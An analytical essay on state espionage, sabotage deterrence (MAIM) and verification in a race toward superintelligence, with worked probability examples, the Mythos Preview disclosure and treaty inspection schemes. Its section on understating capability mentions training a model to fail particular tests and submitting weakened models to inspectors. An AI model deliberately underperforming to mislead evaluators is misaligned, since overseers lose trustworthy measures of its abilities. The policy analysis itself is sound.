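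Espionage is the first step in a proposed escalation ladder. Intelligence agencies learn about a rival's project, and if they find it threatening, their government can covertly spoil its training runs, then openly attack its data centres with cyberweapons, then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state could spy on most AI companies with a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. But spies who read the staff's messages may still not learn how capable a model is.

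The ladder puts theft of model weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, one above espionage. This roughly matches the distinction between stealing a rival's AI capabilities and gathering intelligence about them. A reply posted under a critical article says that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, so that states do not have to depend on spies forever. Perhaps AI systems could carry out these inspections, checking a data centre without revealing its secrets.

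### Objections about what states can see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states are likely to make two kinds of mistake. One is a false positive, an alarm about a threat that does not exist. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, conclude that it was surging ahead, and respond with sabotage. The other is a false negative, a threat that nobody notices, such as a powerful new model design that American spies miss.

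Arnold also describes how fear of false positives could reinforce itself. Each side knows the other may attack if it believes a breakthrough is near, so each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility could cause premature attacks, but reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger. They argue that MAIM would reduce it through inspections, regular talks and an agreed escalation ladder. They are right that governments would fear each other's AI even without the doctrine, but a government that has publicly threatened sabotage will look weak if it ignores an alarm, which gives it another reason to act on doubtful evidence.

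In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects to the red line, the point at which a state would respond. He lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line: a rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing it, and others must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Fully automated AI research would make a poor red line because laboratories can approach it gradually. If AI does 40 per cent of a laboratory's research this year, 60 per cent next year and 80 per cent the year after, no single step obviously justifies an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this automation may already be visible, given how much AI development now relies on coding agents.

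Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to attack if its rival crosses the line, but it needs those inspections to know whether the rival has crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would know if the grid failed, whereas with AI a state may be unsure both where the line is and whether its rival has crossed it.

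Hendrycks and Khoja's answer to the circularity is more persuasive. Spying can provide enough evidence for a first, mild response, and the rival's reaction may reveal more. It would be somewhat reassuring if the rival accepted inspections. Refusing them and starting to fortify its data centres would be some evidence of hostile intentions, though weaker than they suggest, since a laboratory worried about ordinary thieves would also improve its security.

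Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack clearly crosses a line, the victim can see the missiles coming and tell who sent them, and enough of its own missiles will probably survive to retaliate. A state watching a rival's AI programme may have none of these advantages. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

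This deals with the points about retaliation and attribution but makes the visibility problem more serious. A state that retaliates responds to an attack that has already happened, while a state trying to stop a superintelligence in advance must predict what a rival's project will become.

It may also be unable to wait for better evidence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains the difference with a formula for a nuclear first strike. Striking pays only if the prize V is larger than

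(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage if it does not, and I is the cost of acting. With D at 100 and I at 1, the prize must exceed about 12 if the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, but 910 if the chance is 10 per cent. When both sides can retaliate, striking first is therefore unattractive and waiting is fairly safe. The paper argues that waiting is not safe in a race to human-level AI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely. That is a strong assumption. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even against superintelligence.

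Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. These are easier to monitor, but the limit would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that openly provides for "Protective Actions" against states developing superintelligence, including narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. Under the draft, any use of force should stop once the threat has clearly gone, which a government would also need intelligence to establish.

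Sabotage may also make estimates harder, because an attacker would have to judge how much damage it had done and how quickly the project was recovering while the victim tightened its security. Abecassis notes that the computer worm Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and that sabotage in role-playing exercises slowed AI projects without stopping them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that slowing a rival and pushing it towards less risky methods would still be useful.

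### How likely the threats are to work

Oscar Delaney reviewed this debate and put numbers on it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader and divides the argument into three claims:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
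| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities, which are one researcher's judgements, gives about 25 per cent. Lowering each by 15 points would give 11 per cent, and raising each by 15 points would give 48 per cent.

Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely and to have time to react if the decisive advance takes months or years. But it is easier to learn what a laboratory has built than to predict what it will lead to. Influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of AI can become superintelligent. China might therefore have accurate reports from American laboratories and still fail to see the danger.

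In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues also found it very hard to predict what would happen. They give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war will happen: officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might not work, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they think an attack would be especially likely if it were clear that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

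### An illustrative calculation of false alarms

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government regularly reviews intelligence on a rival's AI programme. The rival is making a real dash for dominance in 5 per cent of the periods reviewed. Intelligence catches 90 per cent of those dashes, but also raises an alarm in 10 per cent of the other periods. Over 1,000 periods, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
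|---|---|---|---|
| Real dash | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No dash | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about 32 per cent, are real. Most are false even though the intelligence is good, because dashes are so rare. A government that sabotaged its rival after every alarm would hit harmless projects more than twice as often as dangerous ones.

A government might attack even if it knows that most alarms are false. Suppose sabotage harms the attacker equally whether or not the alarm is real, and always stops a real dash. Attacking is then worthwhile if a successful dash would be a little more than three times as bad for the attacker as that harm. If sabotage works only half the time, a successful dash would have to be about six times as bad. A government that believes its survival is at stake could easily judge it to be that bad.

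False alarms also weaken the threat. Deterrence works only if a rival is much safer when it behaves well. If the government attacks after every alarm, the rival faces a 90 per cent chance of attack in a period when it makes a dash and a 10 per cent chance when it does not. The difference is large, but over ten periods of good behaviour the rival would still face a 65 per cent chance of being attacked at least once. After such an attack, it might see little reason to hold back.

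The government could act only when a second, independent and equally accurate source also raised an alarm. Then 81 per cent of the alarms it acted on would be real, but it would miss 19 per cent of dashes instead of 10 per cent.

If an alarm is probably false, the government has better reason to ask questions than to attack. It could demand an explanation or an inspection, and collect more intelligence while it waited for an answer. These are the most useful steps on the escalation ladder. Covert sabotage works poorly as a warning, because a laboratory that blames a software fault will not know it has been warned. Hendrycks and colleagues value attacks on training runs partly because the results of training are hard to predict, so the victim may not notice the attack.

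### A dash that nobody notices

In the example, a real dash takes place in only 5 of the 860 quiet periods, so a government that takes quiet to mean no dash is right more than 99 per cent of the time. That would be excellent for most purposes, but if one successful dash could give a rival permanent control, the government might not get a chance to correct its mistake.

It could reduce this risk by treating weaker evidence as an alarm. If this let it catch 99 per cent of dashes but raised false alarms in 30 per cent of other periods, missed dashes would fall from 5 to about 0.5 in every 1,000 periods, while false alarms would rise from 95 to 285. Only about 15 per cent of alarms would then be real. Balancing the two errors is a political choice, because it depends on whether leaders fear domination more than an unnecessary war.

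Fast progress makes late warnings more dangerous. If AI research is moving ten times as fast as before, a three-month-old report describes a laboratory that has since made two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. That would be enough time for a government with a source in place and a plan ready, but a government that corrected its estimates as slowly as American agencies did over the missile gap could be too late even if the recursion took a year.

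Leaders must also believe the warning. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, some senior American officials at first refused to accept the evidence of the Soviet atomic test in 1949. The essay suggests that people may recognise superintelligence only gradually. Officials who had already responded to several false alarms would probably be even harder to convince.

### Whether good intelligence calms fears or supplies targets

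Accurate intelligence can reassure a government when its rival is not making a dash. In the example, that is the case 95 per cent of the time, and perfect intelligence would prevent all the mistaken attacks. In the other 5 per cent, it would give the government a clear reason to act and remove the doubt that might have held it back.

The kind of information spies collect matters as well as its accuracy. To calm its own leaders, a government mainly needs to know how capable the rival's AI is and whether that AI has begun to improve itself. To sabotage the project, it needs to know where the data centres are, how they are cooled and powered, and who can get inside. The same source may supply both, so information gathered for reassurance could also help with sabotage. Saddam Hussein faced a similar problem with weapons inspectors, who could have shown that he had no banned weapons but might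 also have told his enemies where his other forces were.

A government that discovers a spy often cannot tell what the spy was after, so it may treat an attempt to measure its AI as preparation for an attack. If it then tightens security sharply, the rival's fears may also become harder to relieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to racing, but warn that if stronger defences prevent covert sabotage, deterrence may depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be much less stable.

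Capability intelligence also does not reveal a rival's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A foreign government might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to gain one, or that the United States would use such an advantage to destroy its rivals.

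Suppose a foreign government thinks each of these has a 50 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. It would then put its chance of being destroyed at 12.5 per cent. If its spies reported that the United States was certainly on course, that estimate would double to 25 per cent. If the United States could also convince it that the chance of an attack was only 10 per cent, the estimate would fall to 5 per cent, below the original 12.5 per cent.

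Such a promise would be hard to make convincing. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage, and a new president might not honour a predecessor's promise. Patell and Guest suggest several ways to discourage a government from breaking its promise or make it harder to do so, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour. They think such measures need only reassure a worried rival enough to keep it from attacking.

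## How the observed side can hide, display or prove its level

A laboratory or government that expects rivals to study its AI can influence what they find. It can hide the AI's capability level, reveal it, make it look higher or lower than it is, or let someone else verify it. Rivals who know this must consider both what a piece of evidence shows and why it reached them.

### Hiding it

Secrecy is most valuable when a rival could easily counter an advantage it knew about. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military communications. American leaders kept quiet about it because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it relied on. In AI, a list of unrepaired software flaws is just as easy to counter if a rival learns what is on it. A model's general ability to find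 flaws is harder to counter, because a rival that hears about it still does not know which flaws to repair.

A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, and Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that forces tend to get less out of a weapon they never practise with. A laboratory that hides a model from most of its engineers likewise loses the work they could do with it. If it lets them all use the model, it has to rely on all of them to keep it secret.

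States may want to keep rivals guessing, even when this could lead to war. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, model two states that begin with no secrets, invest in their armed forces and then bargain. Each has reason to keep the other unsure how strong it has become. Suppose a strong army costs 20, and a rival would concede 60 to any state it was sure had one. A state could then skip the army and still get the 60, as long as the rival believed the army existed. The rival can foresee this, so it will sometimes refuse to concede, and sometimes the army will be real, which could lead to war. A government could similarly let rivals believe in a large secret AI project that it has not funded.

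Ambiguity can also help a country or company with two audiences. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two enemies, one that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack if the country seemed to be growing strong. Whether vagueness protects the country depends on how aggressive the enemies are and how good their intelligence is. A Chinese AI company has a milder version of this problem, since investors may leave if it looks weak and the US government may tighten export controls if it looks strong.

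A rival should usually read little into silence. Suppose a laboratory announces only 30 per cent of its breakthroughs and never falsely claims one. A rival that thought a breakthrough 50 per cent likely should, after hearing nothing, lower its estimate to about 41 per cent. Silence is more suspicious when a laboratory that has always published its test scores suddenly stops.

### Revealing what it can do, but not how

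Governments sometimes gain by revealing secret capabilities. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that governments are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and the adversary may struggle to counter it. In 1983 the United States released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about how its forces had shot down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist changing their procedures.

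A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective, while allegedly feeding it misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes recommends this approach for new weapons, such as a long-range missile.

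Displaying capability suits AI well, because a developer can publish a model's results without its weights or training methods. Revealing a model also gives away less of an advantage if a better one is nearly finished, or if competitors will probably match it within months. A rival should treat the results as a minimum estimate of the developer's level, since the developer may have a stronger model, but should remember that the developer chose which results to show.

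### The disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview

The main AI example is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access for defensive work to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

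Anthropic described three discoveries involving flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a flaw in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine.

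For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. In practice nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but anyone with the document can recalculate the code and check that it matches. By releasing the document later, Anthropic could prove that it had known about a flaw in April without helping attackers in the meantime, but until then the hash is almost no evidence of what it knew.

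The repaired flaws gave rivals hard-to-fake evidence of what Mythos could do, but did not show how often it failed. The planned price of $125 per million output tokens hinted at what the model cost to run, though companies also set prices for other reasons. Google, which builds competing models, was one of the partners and could measure Mythos by using it.

Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that news of the model leaked by accident on 26 March, so Anthropic did not fully control when it came out. The leak may have affected when Anthropic announced the project, but it probably did not cause the project, since by 7 April many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

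### Reactions and coincidences

Some Chinese reactions were clearly responses to the disclosure, because they mentioned Mythos by name. A commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* observed that Anthropic had publicised the threat to prompt defensive work, but withheld the model because releasing it to everyone could cause a catastrophe. By late April, Chinese security experts were warning about attacks using such models, according to The Unvarnished AI Gazette's *From scepticism to concern* (2026). At a private meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* reports that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

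*Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes Chinese security companies and state universities developing AI agents and training specialists in response to the new threat. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that Mythos put critical Chinese infrastructure at serious risk. The disclosure had therefore reached the top of the Chinese security services, but this does not show that it led China to train any model sooner.

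Other events are harder to attribute. In late June a Chinese company and a Japanese one launched security models that they said matched Mythos, according to *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026). The comparison was a reaction to Mythos, but the companies may have started work on the models before April. They also launched two weeks after the American government stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos and Fable 5 to foreigners, which gave foreign competitors a new opportunity, as Gordon (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*.

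OpenAI expanded its programme for giving trusted security researchers access to its models shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but it had existed since February. Ding notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. People also race for reasons more general than a rival's announcement. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes a DeepSeek researcher who keeps working on technology that may end his own career, since other companies would develop it anyway.

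The disclosure may have affected Anthropic's own government most. A company that reveals a powerful model to warn the public also gives its government a reason to control it. Within ten days, the Treasury and other agencies had expressed interest in getting access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The ban on foreign users followed two months later.

### Why a safety warning can speed up a rival

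In Ding's model, the warning contains only laboratory A's proof that its AI is dangerous, which is less than Anthropic's warning contained. Laboratory B knows that advanced laboratories are more likely to have such proof, so the warning also gives B a hint about A's progress.

In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of the laboratories with proof of danger have reached an important technical milestone. B gains 4 by speeding up if A has reached it and loses 6 if A has not, so B wants to speed up only if the chance that A has reached it is at least 60 per cent. If every laboratory with proof published it, that chance would be 70 per cent and B would always speed up.

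But a laboratory can choose whether to publish. In one version of the example, A gains 4 from issuing a warning, partly because defenders can then prevent accidents, but loses an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If B speeds up, A loses a further 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to protect. If B always sped up, only 8 per cent of advanced laboratories with proof would issue a warning, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Only 44 per cent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so B would be wrong to speed up.

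As a result, B speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings, and 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with proof issue one, compared with 28 per cent of the others. A warning then has exactly a 60 per cent chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, so B is indifferent between speeding up and waiting. Silence lowers the chance that A has reached the milestone only slightly, from 22 to 20 per cent, mostly because few laboratories have anything to warn about.

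Paying laboratories to publish warnings can therefore backfire. In the example, each warning lowers the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, but B adds 4 points when it speeds up. If a subsidy raises A's gain from a warning from 4 to 7, more laboratories publish warnings, but B speeds up after each one, so warnings increase the overall risk. Without an outside reward, a laboratory that warns only to prevent an accident it would also suffer has no reason to publish a warning that raises the overall risk.

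A confidential channel works much better. Suppose A can instead warn defenders privately, which lowers the risk by only 2 points because fewer of them hear. When A's gain from a public warning is 4, its gain from a private one is 3.75. For an advanced laboratory, the extra 0.25 from going public is not worth it if B speeds up after more than one public warning in 12. If B sped up more often than that, only the less advanced laboratories would still warn publicly, and B would have no reason to speed up. B therefore speeds up after only about 8 per cent of public warnings, instead of 61 per cent. With the private channel, about a third of laboratories with proof report it, publicly or privately, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as it does without the channel.

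These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real companies. The model assumes that the private channel never leaks, which is a strong assumption for a group as large as Anthropic's partners. It also assumes that B still has a chance to catch up. If A were too far ahead, news of its progress would discourage B.

### Exaggerating and understating

A developer may exaggerate its level to raise money or deter an enemy, as Khrushchev did with missiles. A display can also mislead without being false. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennas on deck, in plain view, while American ships kept their missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked stronger even though the American ones were better. An AI company can create a similar impression by publishing only its model's best test results.

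The observed side has reason to understate its level when looking strong would bring sanctions or sabotage, or push a rival to move faster. A laboratory can release a weaker model than its best, or train a model to fail particular tests. Bad results can therefore be deliberate, but a weak model cannot solve a hard problem it has never seen, so a rival that chooses its own tests should trust good results more than bad ones.

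Claims deserve much less weight than results that are hard to fake. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a laboratory has reached some threshold. If 90 per cent of laboratories above the threshold would boast about it, and 60 per cent of those below would do the same, a boast should raise the estimate to only 27 per cent. If half of those above could solve a given problem in public, but only 2 per cent of those below could, a public solution should raise the estimate from 20 to 86 per cent.

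A company's motives help a rival decide how much to discount its claims. In June 2026 Anthropic called on the leading laboratories to slow or pause frontier research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a share listing days earlier. A rival could reasonably treat Anthropic's forecasts with more caution for that reason, but the repaired OpenBSD flaw was real regardless of the company's motives.

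### Whether a laboratory can be secure and still be gauged

Tight security may frighten rivals, because if they can no longer see a laboratory's progress, they may assume it is hiding something dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that American officials reacted this way to Iraq, taking its obstruction of weapons inspectors as evidence that it had banned weapons. But the sites Iraq protected most included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that guarded him, which had also concealed the weapons programmes. Inspecting them would have shown his enemies how to reach him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for the usual explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

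A laboratory can guard its technology and still disclose how advanced it is. Limits on copying files protect a model's weights but do not stop the company from publishing test scores or letting outsiders try the model under supervision. Anthropic did this with Mythos. Some security measures also hide the model's level, though. A rule against discussing work with outsiders protects algorithmic secrets, but it also stops gossip from which a rival might learn that the model is less impressive than it feared.

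War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* recommends revealing some military capabilities and hiding others, partly to make adversaries waste money. A rival that knows this may not be reassured by results that a laboratory has chosen to release. A laboratory can therefore make its technology much harder to steal without making its level much harder to judge, but only if it wants rivals to know that level and gives them evidence they can check.

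### Why reassuring inspections are rare

Agreed inspections could provide that evidence, but they may reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason countries so rarely agree to limit weapons. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting side a military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection can do both.

Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, a state in their model keeps to an agreement if

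[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, G is the gain if it does, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the state loses if the agreement ends, and τ is the chance that others detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. With invented values of λ = 0.2, G = 20, k = 1 and S = 10, inspectors need to catch only 12.5 per cent of attempts. If the state can cheat faster, so that λ is 0.4, they need to catch half.

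The model assumes that everyone learns immediately when cheating succeeds. That is doubtful for AI, because a government could keep using a powerful AI system in secret. If others were no more likely to detect success than an attempt, the required detection rates in these examples would rise to 30 and 70 per cent.

Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors inside a factory could be sure what it was making. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed how small its military stocks were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it.

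The United States and the Soviet Union later found a way round this problem for medium-range missiles. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept them on their own soil. The eventual treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

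Large data centres are hard to hide, but, as with aircraft production, it is hard to tell whether the work inside them is civilian or military. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both kinds of use. AI chips can switch between them within days.

### What verification would show a treaty partner

Proposals for verifying an AI agreement rely mainly on three kinds of check:

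| Check | What the partner would learn | What could stay secret | What spies could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute use | Whether declared chips carried out a forbidden training run | Weights, data and training methods | Whether there are undeclared chips |
| Test results | Whether a model is above an agreed threshold | Its exact scores and how the developer trained it | Whether the developer has a stronger model |
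| Data-centre inspections | How many chips a site has, and of what type | The work the chips are doing | Whether there are hidden sites, or staff moved equipment before a visit |

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would check that the records on a random sample of chips matched the training runs the owner had declared. The sample could be quite small. If a forbidden run used 5 per cent of a country's declared chips and left a record on each, inspectors who checked 60 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that had been used in the run.

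The method fails if the run uses chips that nobody declared. Estimates of chip smuggling into China are so uncertain that inspectors there could not tell from sales records how many chips to expect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would have countries gather their AI chips into monitored sites and would allow inspections of places suspected of hiding more. Many of those suspicions would most likely come from intelligence services.

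Sharing test results would let a country choose to show a partner how capable its models are. Like the missile sensor, a test could report only whether a model was above the limit. This would hide which country was ahead, which could help preserve a pause if the country behind would otherwise be tempted to race. But the developer could submit a weakened model. To guard against this, inspectors could hash the tested model's weights and compare the result with hashes from the chips that run the developer's everyday work. They would not need a copy of the weights, but they would still have to rule out a stronger model elsewhere.

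An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see how the building gets its power and cooling, which would help anyone planning the kind of sabotage that MAIM threatens. The two sides could keep inspectors out of those areas or have a neutral organisation do the inspections. Coe and Vaynman favour neutral monitors in principle, but warn that a rival's spies may infiltrate them, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq.

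Espionage is most useful as a second check, because spies and inspectors are likely to miss different things. If inspectors miss 30 per cent of violations and spies miss half, together they miss only 15 per cent, provided their mistakes are independent. But a government that uses a spy's report to accuse its partner may expose the spy. It could ask to inspect a suspicious building without explaining why, though the choice of building might still expose the spy.

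Satellites and spies might be enough to verify a simple limit, such as a ban on new data centres above a certain size, without inspections. Verifying a limit on what laboratories may train would need much more cooperation. If the laboratories also tightened their security against theft, foreign spies would see less, and each country might have to accept more inspection to give its partner the same confidence.
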